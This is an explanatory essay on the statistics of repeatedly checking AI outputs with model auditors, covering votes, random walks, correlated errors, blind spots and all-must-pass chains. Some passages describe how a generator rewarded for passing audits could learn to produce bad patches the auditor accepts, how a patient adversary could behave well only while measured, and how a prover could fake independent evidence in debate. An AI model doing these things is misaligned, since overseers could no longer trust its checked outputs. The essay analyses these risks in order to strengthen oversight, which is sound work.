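The lead-by-k rule sets no maximum number of calls. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) studies voting with a fixed number of calls, after which the most common answer wins. If a wrong answer has five votes and the correct answer gets its first vote with three calls left, the correct answer can no longer win. In experiments with 16 calls, between 2% and 46% of the runs that produced a correct answer at least once still chose a wrong one. In most of these failures, the correct answer could still have won when it first appeared but got too few votes afterward.

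As with repeated verdicts, a fixed vote can stop early once no other answer can overtake the leader. Stopping early saved 28% to 30% of calls in the 16-call experiments, and it can never save more than half. If the most common answer's probability exceeds the next one's by m, the fraction saved approaches m/(1 + m) as the budget grows, which is 17% for m = 0.2.

Li and Li also show that voting can be much less reliable when wrong answers are alike. Suppose each call gives the correct answer 30% of the time, no valid answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote over 16 calls then picks the correct answer only 7.4% of the time. If the wrong responses are instead spread evenly over 32 answers, the vote is correct 88.7% of the time.

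Meyerson and colleagues had suggested rewording prompts to break up recurring errors. Li and Li tried something similar by asking a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to sort 16 words and shuffling the words before each call. Single answers were no more accurate than before, but the accuracy of the vote rose from 57.4% to 78.5% because the model repeated the same wrong answer less often. Shuffling isn't a dependable remedy, though, since on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro an initial gain of 6.3 points shrank to 0.3 in a later test on 768 questions.

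A voting system can also refuse to answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one such rule in *BARS*. It tracks the gap between the two most common answers, stops sampling early if the gap is clearly large, and refuses to answer if the remaining budget is too small to settle which is more common. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, on 80 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, with at most 16 samples per question. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

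| Benchmark | Questions refused | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy of a 16-sample vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15 of 80 | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| MATH | 40 of 80 | 82.5% | 73.8% |

On MATH, the refusals prevented 14 of the vote's 21 wrong answers but also withheld 26 correct ones. Refusing at this rate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as no answer. These tests used a version of the rule without proven error limits. The version with proven limits needs about 1,600 to 2,000 samples even when the leading answer is 40 percentage points ahead.

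In a chain of steps like MAKER's, a refusal would interrupt the run but show where a person or a stronger model should intervene. A cap of 17 votes per step would have left only step 10,241 undecided. But Liu and colleagues prove guarantees about the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer wins by three votes to none in 73% of races, with no sign of an error.

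## When the auditor repeats the same mistake

The calculations for walks, medians and elimination assumed that the auditor treats all bad outputs alike. With f = 0.4, every bad patch had an acceptance rate θ of 0.4, so a long enough walk would reject it. Real auditors accept some bad patches much more often than others. A more realistic model gives each output its own θ and treats the verdicts as independent only once θ is fixed.

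This model applies whenever the order of the verdicts carries no information, so that "accept, accept, reject" is as likely as "reject, accept, accept", and the auditing could go on indefinitely. By de Finetti's theorem, the verdicts then behave exactly as if someone had drawn a θ for the output from some distribution and tossed a coin with that bias for every audit. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) applies the theorem to repeated calls of a language model. If the calls use the same prompt in fresh context windows, their order should carry no information, since nothing distinguishes the third call from the seventh.

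The *verdict correlation*, ρ, measures how widely θ varies. It is the correlation between two verdicts on the same output, among outputs of the same true quality. A bad output passes two audits with probability θ², so for bad outputs

ρ = (average of θ² − f²)/(f(1 − f)).

The numerator is the variance of θ. If all bad outputs have the same θ, ρ is 0, and if every bad output either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1.

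### Where a long walk ends

For a single output, the gambler's ruin formula still holds, with θ in place of p. A walk with limits at ±h accepts the output with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − θ)/θ)^h).

If θ is above one half, (1 − θ)/θ is below 1, so its power shrinks to zero as h grows and the probability of acceptance tends to 1. If θ is below one half, the power grows without limit and the probability of acceptance tends to 0. The walk's false-acceptance rate is the average of these probabilities over all bad outputs. As h grows, the rate therefore tends to the share of bad outputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half, and a longer walk can't remove this error.

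For example, suppose θ among bad patches follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with mean 0.4 and ρ = 0.3. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives ρ = 1/(a + b + 1) for a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, so here a is about 0.93 and b about 1.40. Then 35.7% of bad patches have θ above one half. A walk with limits at ±12 already accepts that share of bad patches, compared with 40% for a single audit and the 0.76% predicted by the formula for independent verdicts.

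The company would notice nothing unusual while running this walk. The walk takes about 40 calls on average, fewer than the 59 expected if the calls were independent, because many patches have a θ far from one half and their counts quickly reach a limit.

More audits make the verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's experiment, the majority verdict from 11 calls to the judge matched the majority verdict from 50 about 95% of the time, compared with about 87% for a single call. But when the judge usually gets a question wrong, extra calls make the wrong verdict more stable.

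### Moving the threshold

The weighted walk has a break-even rate other than one half, and it accepts outputs whose θ is above that rate. A company can move that threshold by changing the weights. The table shows the result for very long walks when good patches mirror the bad ones, with a mean θ of 0.6 and the same ρ. The last column assumes that half the patches are good.

| Threshold for θ | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Bad share of accepted patches |
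|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 58% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 4% | 19% |

A stricter threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The distributions of θ among good and bad patches limit which combinations of error rates are possible. More calls can't overcome that limit, because even auditing a patch forever would reveal only its θ. In this example, a θ of 0.9 is only 2.8 times as common among good patches as among bad ones, so a patch known to have that θ still has a 26% chance of being bad.

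### When correlation only slows convergence

Aksu proves the corresponding result for majority votes. The voters share some circumstance S, such as the same training data or the same confusing output, and each is right with probability p(S). As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. This limit is above zero exactly when some circumstances make the typical voter worse than chance.

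If p(S) is always above one half, correlation only slows convergence. Suppose half the bad patches have θ = 0.32 and the other half have θ = 0.48. The mean is still 0.4, and ρ is about 0.03. With limits at ±12, the walk accepts about 14% of these bad patches, mostly those with θ = 0.48. Widening the limits to ±49 brings the rate below 1%, but a patch with θ = 0.48 then takes nearly 1,200 calls.

The value of ρ alone doesn't determine which of these cases applies. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives the exact range of possible floors for a given mean and correlation. For a mean of 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, the floor can be anywhere from 6.4% to 73.6%. Both extremes have nearly the same distribution of θ. About 6.4% of bad outputs always pass, 26.4% never do, and the remaining 67.2% have a θ very close to one half. A long walk rejects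 this last group if its θ is just below one half and accepts it if its θ is just above. The 35.7% figure therefore depends on both ρ and the Beta distribution.

Adding votes can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. In an example adapted from Liu's work on voting curves, a judge is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the outputs and 30% of the time on the rest. Overall, a single verdict is right 60% of the time, and a majority of five 63%. With many more votes, accuracy falls back to 60%, because the majority becomes certain to be wrong on the harder outputs. Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes increased.

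### Medians and elimination

The median has the same limitation. As the number of scores grows, it approaches the auditor's own median score for that output. If the auditor usually gives a patch 80 points and the patch deserves 55, the median of a thousand scores will be about 80. Repetition removes the effect of occasionally misreading a file, but not the 25-point error.

Choosing the highest median makes this worse, because the company is likely to pick a patch that the auditor overrates. Suppose all the patches have a true quality of 50 and the auditor's fixed errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The auditor will overrate the top-scoring patch by about 14 points on average if there are eight patches, and by about 32 if there are 800.

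If elimination runs to the end, it returns the candidate with the highest θ, which is the most persuasive one but not necessarily a good one. In the earlier pool of 20 patches with a single good one, if acceptance rates are drawn from the two Beta distributions above, the good patch has the highest θ only about 17% of the time. Choosing at random would find it 5% of the time, so elimination still helps, but under conditional independence elimination would almost always succeed. Adding bad patches makes success less likely, because one of them is then more likely to have a θ close to 1.

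The parallel walks also can no longer abstain when none of the 20 patches is good. When the auditor's errors were independent, the walks released a bad patch only about 0.9% of the time in this case. When the auditor repeats its mistakes, about seven of the 20 bad patches have a θ above one half, and at least one of them almost always reaches the winning line.

### Three patterns of dependence

The floor comes from errors tied to a particular output, such as a subtle bug that the auditor misses on most calls. Errors can depend on each other in two other ways that can look similar in the data but have different remedies.

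An auditor may be too lenient or too strict toward all outputs at once. Zhu defines a judge's leniency as its average total score minus the average true total. Leniency can also change from task to task. Suppose the auditor has t = 0.9 and f = 0.7 on half of the tasks, and t = 0.3 and f = 0.1 on the other half. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.4. A long plain walk accepts every output on the first half of the tasks and none on the second. It therefore accepts half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, so acceptance doesn't indicate whether an output is good.

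Comparing patches solves this problem. Since t − f is 0.2 on both kinds of task, comparing the auditor's separate verdicts on a good and a bad patch for the same task picks the good one 60% of the time. Repeated comparisons can raise this as close to 100% as the company likes. They don't remove errors tied to a particular patch, though, because an unusually persuasive bad patch keeps winning.

The company can't tell from the value of ρ whether errors come from shared leniency or are tied to individual outputs. In this example, ρ is 0.375 for bad outputs, higher than in the Beta example. The company can find out by auditing different bad patches for the same task. Shared leniency makes the verdicts on those patches agree unusually often, while errors tied to individual outputs don't.

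An auditor can be so severe on a task that it rejects every output. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every output for their task. Comparisons can't help here, since a program that rejects everything gives no information about which output is better. But with several candidates, the company can easily spot the pattern and ask for a new program.

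The third pattern is dependence between successive calls, for example when the auditor can see its previous verdict. Suppose it copies that verdict half of the time and otherwise judges afresh, with θ = 0.4 for every bad patch. Long runs of the same verdict become common, and a walk with limits at ±12 accepts 14.6% of bad patches. But the influence of any one verdict fades after a few calls, and in the long run the patch still passes only 40% of its audits, so moving the limits to ±36 lowers the error to 0.7%. The walk then takes about 180 calls. This dependence makes the walk about three times as long but puts no lower bound on the error. The dependence resembles the correlation that Morandi simulated between debate rounds.

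Order matters in such a sequence, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply. Liu likewise excludes cases with feedback between calls or where a server reuses hidden state across calls. A company can check for this pattern by measuring how often verdicts agree when they are neighbours and when they are many calls apart. If only the neighbours agree unusually often, the dependence is between calls, and giving each audit a fresh context may remove it.

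### Measuring the correlation

The company can estimate ρ from just two verdicts per output if it knows which outputs are bad. In Han's method, it audits each bad output twice and puts the shares of single and double acceptances into the formula for ρ.

Suppose the company audits each of 500 bad patches twice, and 116 pass both times, 168 pass once and 216 never pass. The patches pass 400 of the 1,000 audits, so f is 0.4. The share that passed twice, 116/500 = 0.232, estimates the average of θ². This gives ρ = (0.232 − 0.16)/0.24 = 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.04. If the verdicts were conditionally independent, about 80 patches would pass twice and 240 would pass once.

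The same test on good patches gives the correlation between their verdicts. Mixing good and bad patches would produce a positive correlation even if the verdicts were conditionally independent, because good patches pass more often.

Han requires the bad outputs to come from the same model whose work the auditor will check, because errors planted by hand or taken from another model may be easier to catch. Han cites Tsui, who found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

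In Han's simulation with 4,000 outputs and a true ρ of 0.30, two verdicts per output gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly the right value. Detecting blind spots took far more verdicts. Han compared a simulated auditor that always accepted 10% of bad outputs with one that accepted the same share 97% of the time. The two were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per output and clearly different with 50. This difference hardly matters for a walk, which accepts such outputs either way, but it matters for a rule that requires every check to pass. Han's tests all used synthetic data, so they confirm that the estimator works but don't show how large ρ is for real auditors.

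For a walk, the company needs to know the share of bad outputs with θ above one half, and two verdicts leave that share very uncertain. The company can estimate it directly by auditing 200 known bad patches 25 times each and counting those that pass more than half of their audits. This takes 5,000 calls, but the company has to do it only once for each combination of auditor and patch-writing model.

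Two verdicts can still settle whether voting is worthwhile. Liu proves that a majority of three changes average accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. The majority is guaranteed to be more accurate than one call if split pairs, with one correct verdict and one wrong, are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong verdicts. In the 500-patch example, 168 pairs are split and 116 have two wrong verdicts, so an improvement isn't guaranteed. With the Beta distribution, three votes lower the false-acceptance rate from 40% to only 38.2%, whereas independent votes would lower it to 35.2%.

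Liu tested this on two yes/no language tasks with small open models. Two calls to Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature disagreed on about 0.6% of examples, and the bounds ruled out a gain of more than half a percentage point from three or five votes. For Phi-4-mini at a high temperature, with the question reworded on every call, the bounds guaranteed a gain of at least 0.72 percentage points from three votes, and a test with a third call showed a gain of 4.65 percentage points.

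The best auditor for a single call may therefore not be the best for voting. In one of Liu's comparisons, a single call to Phi-4-mini at a high temperature was 0.86 points less accurate than one to Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature, but after five votes Phi-4-mini was 1.04 points more accurate. Raising Llama's temperature, which adds randomness, increased its benefit from voting but made its single verdicts less accurate.

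*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) supports measuring a judge before choosing a procedure. It separates the randomness of calls from the effect of the prompt's wording, and finds that a judge can become more stable in one respect and less stable in the other. On 120 new items, the option chosen from the measurements, either one call or a vote, did better than the other option. The paper's guarantees also require independent calls, and it leaves dependent calls to future work.

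### Tests on repeated model verifiers

Several tests published in September 2026 show that running a modern judge repeatedly can add little. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents that had read only part of their assigned files admitted it in their reports. The judge examined each of 774 runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Random variation between calls therefore had little effect on the results, but these figures don't measure how often the judge was consistently wrong.

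*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) measured accuracy directly, on 30 questions about legal documents. Voting over three calls with the same prompt changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to each question all twelve times, so voting couldn't change its answers. Varying the prompt didn't produce a clear improvement either, and for one model it more than doubled the cost of a three-call vote. But with only 30 questions, the test could have missed a modest gain.

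In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated artificial verdicts, 35% of which were wrong at random. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good and bad items, from 65.8% to 77.4%. The researchers then made the verdicts share more of their errors while keeping each verdict's error rate the same. The gain from voting fell to zero when all five verdicts shared the same errors.

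They also tested real verifiers with five verdicts per item, abstaining when fewer than four of the five agreed.

| Verifiers | Balanced accuracy | Items decided | Accuracy on decided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low measured dependence | 80.2% | 58.7% | 91.9% |
| Shared cause of error | 72.2% | 90.5% | 74.9% |

The verifiers with shared errors agreed more often, but their agreement was less reliable. A company that judged auditors by how often they agree would have chosen the worse group. The stopping rules for walks have the same weakness, because a quick run of matching verdicts looks like strong evidence.

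Hu and colleagues also compared sources of a second verdict. Running the same model again gave an error overlap of 0.78 and added 0.013 to their measure of performance. For a variant from the same model family, the overlap was 0.54 and the gain was 0.046. For a model from another family, the overlap was 0.32 and the gain was 0.091. This ordering is plausible, but other measures of association in the same comparison are highest for the models from different families, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

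They used such measurements to decide which verifier to call next and when to stop. This gave slightly higher balanced accuracy than always making five calls (65.4% compared with 63.8%) and used 3.4 calls per item. Their system also monitors how often the verifiers disagree and stops relying on its earlier measurements when that rate changes. Without such a check, a company could keep trusting a value of ρ that no longer applies.

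### Evidence from an interested party

Measuring ρ in advance is less reassuring when whoever supplies the outputs wants them to pass. This problem has come up in research on AI debate, in which AI systems argue about a question to help a person judge an answer that would be too hard to check alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge.

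An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, says in its research agenda that the method uses "multiple independent pieces of evidence" to make arguments stable. If each of 101 independent pieces is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is practically never wrong.

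The blog post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* objects that a prover could supply evidence that only looks independent. Suppose all 101 pieces rely on the same hidden assumption, which is false in 10% of debates. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, so a judge who checks pieces one at a time finds the error rate expected of honest evidence. But the majority is wrong in 10% of debates, however many pieces the prover adds. The prover also decides where the errors coincide, so the judge doesn't know which pieces to check together.

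The post proposes estimating the correlation from past debates and using it to calculate a worst-case failure rate. With a 10% error rate per piece and a correlation of 0.01, the majority can fail up to 0.6% of the time, however many pieces there are. The post calls this limit exact, but in its own example, where the correlation is 1, the formula gives 36% and the true rate is 10%. Liu's result shows that at this error rate the formula is exact only for correlations up to about 0.44. Above that, it overestimates the worst-case failure rate, so using it is safe but likely to lead to sound evidence being rejected.

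The argument applies to a majority-vote theorem in an earlier version of the debate paper. The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer contains that theorem and defines stability in a way that allows any dependence between errors. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, so overturning the majority requires at least a quarter of the supporting studies to be flawed. If each supporting study has a 5% chance of a critical flaw, an average of 5% of them are flawed, so the chance that a quarter or more are flawed is at most 20%. This limit holds even if all the flaws have one cause, but adding more studies doesn't lower it.

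In the revised protocol, an unstable argument makes the debate less useful but no less safe. An honest prover may lose if its only available argument is unstable, but an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can still beat it on average. This is like an auditor rejecting some good patches to avoid accepting bad ones.

A company that audits patches is in a better position than the judge in the post because it can measure the correlation by running the auditor twice on each of a set of patches known to be bad. However, future patches may differ from those in the test. If training rewards the patch-writing model for passing audits, the model may learn to produce the kinds of bad patches that the auditor usually accepts. Both f and ρ can then rise after the company has measured them. Repeating the test on recent patches helps, but a patient adversary could behave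 well for as long as the measurements last, as noted in the post.

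## Chains of checks that must all pass

Many agent systems use a stricter rule than a walk or a vote. They check an output several times, release it only if every check accepts it, and otherwise generate a new one. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied a similar rule to mathematical proofs, but sent rejected proofs back to the model for revision. Their system accepted a proof only if it passed all five runs of a model verifier. With each of three base models, including GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

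### Repeated checking with regeneration

Watts and Sokol (2024) studied a more general rule in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, and named it *repeated checking with regeneration* in a 2026 version of the paper. A language model writes an output, and n identical checkers vote on it. If enough approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the model writes another. The strictest setting requires all n checkers to approve.

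The method was tested on two tasks, each with a single prompt. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, GPT-3.5 acted as a customer service bot with a secret password, and one attack prompt made it reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. Checkers built from similar models judged every response 50 times. They had t = 0.73 and f = 0.21 on the algebra task, and t = 0.95 and f = 0.18 on the password task.

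Watts and Sokol then ran each system with six checkers until it had released 1,000 responses. The share of bad responses fell from 62% to 15.6% on the algebra task and from 22% to 3.2% on the password task. The algebra system generated 2,405 responses to release 1,000, while the password system generated 1,137. The algebra system cost 6.6 times as much as answering without checks.

The 2026 version gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula produces the predicted rates of 15.5% and 2.2% bad responses only if three approvals are enough. This fits the 2024 description, in which four disapprovals trigger a new response. With four approvals, the formula gives 3.7% for the algebra task. Requiring all six would lower the rate to 0.08%, but the model would write about 18 responses for each one released, at 48 times the original cost. Requiring nine approvals out of 13 would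 be safer and cheaper, with 0.05% bad responses at 17 times the original cost. These checkers wrongly reject more than a quarter of good responses, so requiring all six to approve discards most good responses.

All these predictions assume that every bad response has the same chance of approval. Watts and Sokol also made predictions using each sampled response's own approval rate as an estimate of its θ. On the algebra task, a tenfold reduction in failures adds 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked response by the first method and 9.9 times by the second. On the password task, the figures are 3.5 and 13.4. The second method gives higher figures because the most persuasive bad responses keep passing as the rule gets stricter.

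By the second method, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take about 109 times the cost of an unchecked response on the algebra task and 160 times on the password task. Samples of 62 and 11 bad responses are too small to support this extrapolation. If one bad response in 1,000 to the password attack always passed, the failure rate could never fall below about 0.03%, and a sample of 11 would almost certainly not include such a response. Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially as spending grows, provided that the response with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this.

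### The odds law

The arithmetic is simpler when every check must pass. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, a good output passes k checks with probability t^k and a bad one with probability f^k. By Bayes' theorem, passing them all multiplies the odds that the output is good by

t^k/f^k = (t/f)^k.

Aksu calls this the odds law. In the published example, 55% of outputs are good before any checks, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by four. The odds start at 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 and reach 1.22 × 4^5, or about 1,252, after five acceptances. The chance that the output is bad is then 0.08%, below the target of one in a thousand, compared with 0.32% after four acceptances. Aksu reproduced the predicted reliability in simulations for a companion report, *Maestro Order* (2026).

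Requiring an output to pass all five checks means rejecting most outputs. The probability that an output is good and passes all five is 0.55 × 0.8^5 = 0.1802, and the probability that it is bad and passes all five is 0.45 × 0.2^5 = 0.0001. Only 18% of outputs pass, so the company generates 5.5 outputs on average for each one it releases. Running all five checks on every output takes 33 calls on average per released output, counting each generation and each check as one call. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system can stop checking an output at its first rejection without changing which outputs pass. This reduces the average to 19 calls, but the company still has to generate 5.5 outputs.

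How fast this number grows depends on both acceptance rates. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for small errors, the number of outputs generated per release grows as (1/error)^α, where

α = ln(1/t)/ln(t/f).

In Aksu's example α is 0.16, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 1.4 times as many outputs. For the auditor with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, α is 1.26, and the same cut takes 18 times as many. Starting from even odds, twelve acceptances in a row would reduce that auditor's error to 0.76%, but only about one patch in 912 would pass all twelve.

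### Lenient checkers of proofs

The rule works much better with lenient auditors, because they seldom reject good outputs. With t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, as in the tests on student programs, it takes 20 acceptances to raise the odds that an output is good by a factor of 139. If half the outputs are good, the company generates an average of only 4.5 outputs for each one it releases, assuming independent verdicts.

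Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that model verifiers of proofs are lenient in this way, often overlooking errors but usually having a sound reason when they report one. They found that taking a majority vote among repeated checks barely helped, while rejecting a proof if any check found an error improved results steadily as they added checks.

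Huang and colleagues' best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks. On 1,000 graded proofs of Olympiad problems, it reduced the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%. The share of correct proofs it accepted also fell, from 92% to 85%, but part of that loss is probably due to grading errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected, and found critical errors in ten of them. Only four of the objections were nonsense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so a strict rule with that model would throw away good proofs.

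The checks at three scales give the verifier up to three chances to find each error. If the checks had missed errors independently, only about 4% of the wrong proofs would have passed, compared with the actual 18%. The comparison is rough, since reading a quarter of a proof is a different task from reading all of it, but it suggests that the checks missed many of the same errors.

### Why later checks add less

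A bad output with personal acceptance rate θ passes k checks with probability θ^k. The share of all bad outputs that pass is therefore the average of θ^k, known as the *k-th moment* of θ. The same holds for good outputs, so Bayes' theorem gives

odds after k checks = starting odds × (average of θ^k over good outputs)/(average of θ^k over bad outputs).

Han first considers an auditor that never rejects a good output. The numerator is then 1, and the odds are the starting odds divided by m_k, the k-th moment for bad outputs. If every bad output has θ = f, then m_k = f^k and the formula reduces to the odds law.

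If θ varies, the first checks mostly remove the bad outputs that are easy to recognise. The auditor tends to miss the ones that remain, so the next check catches a smaller share of them. Of the bad outputs that have passed k checks, a share m_(k+1)/m_k also passes the next one. If θ has a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, this share is (a + k)/(a + b + k), which approaches 1 as k grows.

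In Han's main example, f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, which gives a = 0.7 and b = 1.63. The first check accepts 30% of the bad outputs. The second accepts 51% of the bad outputs that passed the first, and the tenth accepts 86% of those that passed the first nine. The first acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an output is good by 3.3, and the tenth multiplies them by only 1.17. The table assumes that half the outputs are good before any checks.

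| Checks passed | Reliability predicted by the odds law | Reliability with ρ = 0.3 | Actual error divided by predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 |

A company that tested only one check would see nothing wrong, because the two predictions agree there.

If the checks are independent, each extra one cuts the error by about 70%. After k correlated checks, the error is roughly proportional to 1/k^1.63, so doubling the number of checks cuts it by about two-thirds. Reaching 99.9% reliability takes six independent checks or about 65 correlated ones.

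These figures are calculated from an assumed distribution. In a test on simulated verdicts, Han fitted the distribution to eight verdicts per output and predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks; the true value was 95.3%. A close match was expected because the simulated auditor followed the same kind of distribution that Han fitted. Watts and Sokol's 50 verdicts per response are the kind of real data the method needs, but with only one prompt per task, they can't show how θ varies across the tasks a system would handle in use.

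In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues derived the same moments while working out what AI agents cost to run. They consider an agent that retries each step of a task until a candidate passes all its checks. When candidates differ in how easily they pass, the powers t^k and f^k in the cost formula become averages of θ^k, as in Han's. They also give a version that allows any dependence between the checks on one candidate. It needs only the probability that an attempt produces a good output that passes and the probability that it produces a bad one that passes. A company can measure both directly on labelled outputs.

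If each step of a 100-step task gets ten checks under the conditions in the table, the odds law predicts that the task will fail about 0.06% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, it fails 84% of the time.

### The blind-spot ceiling

A *blind spot* is a kind of bad output that the auditor accepts every time. If a share w of bad outputs falls into blind spots, the moment m_k can never drop below w. When a share p₀ of outputs is good at the start and the auditor never rejects those, reliability can't exceed

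p₀/(p₀ + (1 − p₀)w).

If half the outputs are good and one bad output in ten falls in a blind spot, the ceiling is 0.5/0.55, or 90.9%, however many checks the company runs. Equivalently, all the checks together can multiply the odds that an output is good by at most 1/w, which is ten here. If only one output in ten is good, the ceiling drops to 53%.

Deterministic programs are the extreme case because they return the same verdict on the same output every time. Every bad output they accept is therefore in a blind spot, and running them again adds nothing. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested such programs in its own catalogue of agent tasks by deliberately damaging outputs, and found 47 defective checks that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of references, so it never examined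 a fake case from a law report missing from that list.

After repairs, the checks caught all 209 damaged outputs in the test set, but the score was perfect because the checks had been repaired against that same set. When Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged outputs. A company that estimates w from errors it already knows about can overestimate its checks in the same way.

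### When more checks do harm

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor accepts every good output. Real auditors repeatedly reject some good outputs, such as correct code in an unusual style, so a long chain of checks filters out good outputs as well as bad ones.

Han's example keeps the same bad outputs, but θ for good outputs now follows a Beta(8, 4) distribution. Their average acceptance rate is 0.67, more than twice the 0.3 for bad outputs, so the odds law predicts that every check helps. The table again starts with half the outputs good.

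| Checks | Reliability predicted by the odds law | Actual reliability | Outputs generated per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 8.7 |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 27 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% | 119 |

Reliability peaks at 78.7% with five checks. The fifth check still helps, because it accepts 75% of the surviving good outputs and 74% of the surviving bad ones. The sixth accepts 76% of the good ones and 78% of the bad ones, so it lowers the odds that a surviving output is good. A company that goes from five checks to 20 generates nearly 14 times as many outputs and gets a less reliable result.

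In a long chain, the outcome depends on outputs with θ close to 1, since few others pass every check. In this example, more bad outputs than good ones nearly always pass. This can't be seen from the average rates t and f, which determine only whether the first check helps.

Wrongly rejecting good outputs makes the released output more likely to be bad, even when the system retries until it accepts one. In Zhao and colleagues' formula for this process, if an attempt yields an accepted good output with probability A and an accepted bad one with probability B, the released output is bad with probability B/(A + B). Wrong rejections lower A and so raise this probability, because the replacement for a rejected good output may be a bad one that passes. This contradicts Han's suggestion that regeneration removes the problem because a wrong rejection then requires only another attempt.

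Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model judge to an existing check, and requiring both to accept, can't raise the false-acceptance rate f (the chance that a given bad output passes), whatever the judge does. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but the share of bad outputs among those released can still rise if the judge rejects good outputs at a higher rate than bad ones. Adding a judge is therefore safe for a system that gets one attempt and abstains if it fails, but it can reduce the reliability of a system that retries until an output passes.

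### Retrying on a task that is too hard

Retries are most dangerous when the generator can't do the task at all. Every candidate is then bad, so if bad candidates have any chance of passing, a system that retries until one passes will eventually release a bad output.

Suppose the company allows 20 attempts with five checks each, and f = 0.3. If the verdicts are independent, the probability that a bad output gets through is 4.7%. With ρ = 0.3, each attempt has a 4.9% chance of passing, and the probability that at least one of the 20 passes is 63%. The rule's safety therefore depends partly on limiting retries. When the system reaches the limit, it should abstain. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a policy of keeping the last candidate, but this releases an output that the auditor has just rejected.

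Revising a rejected output can be riskier than replacing it. In Huang and Yang's system, the model sees the verifier's list of objections and rewrites the proof to address them. This often repairs real errors, but it can also turn an error the verifier notices into one it misses. Huang and Yang report that a few more runs of the verifier would very likely catch a critical error it had missed, but they had not measured how often. For two of their three models, they used a low sampling temperature of 0.1, which probably made the five verdicts more alike.

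### Compared with the two-sided walk

Unlike a chain of checks, a gambler's ruin walk can recover from a rejection. If verdicts are independent, the walk also needs fewer calls for the same error. In Aksu's example, a lead of five acceptances is as strong evidence as five acceptances in a row. A walk that releases an output at +5 and discards it at −1 accepts 75% of good outputs and takes about 12 calls per release, compared with 33% and 19 calls for five checks that must all pass. Aksu compares the chain with a vote among the generator's own answers, which would need about 1,400 samples, but much of that difference comes from having a good auditor at all.

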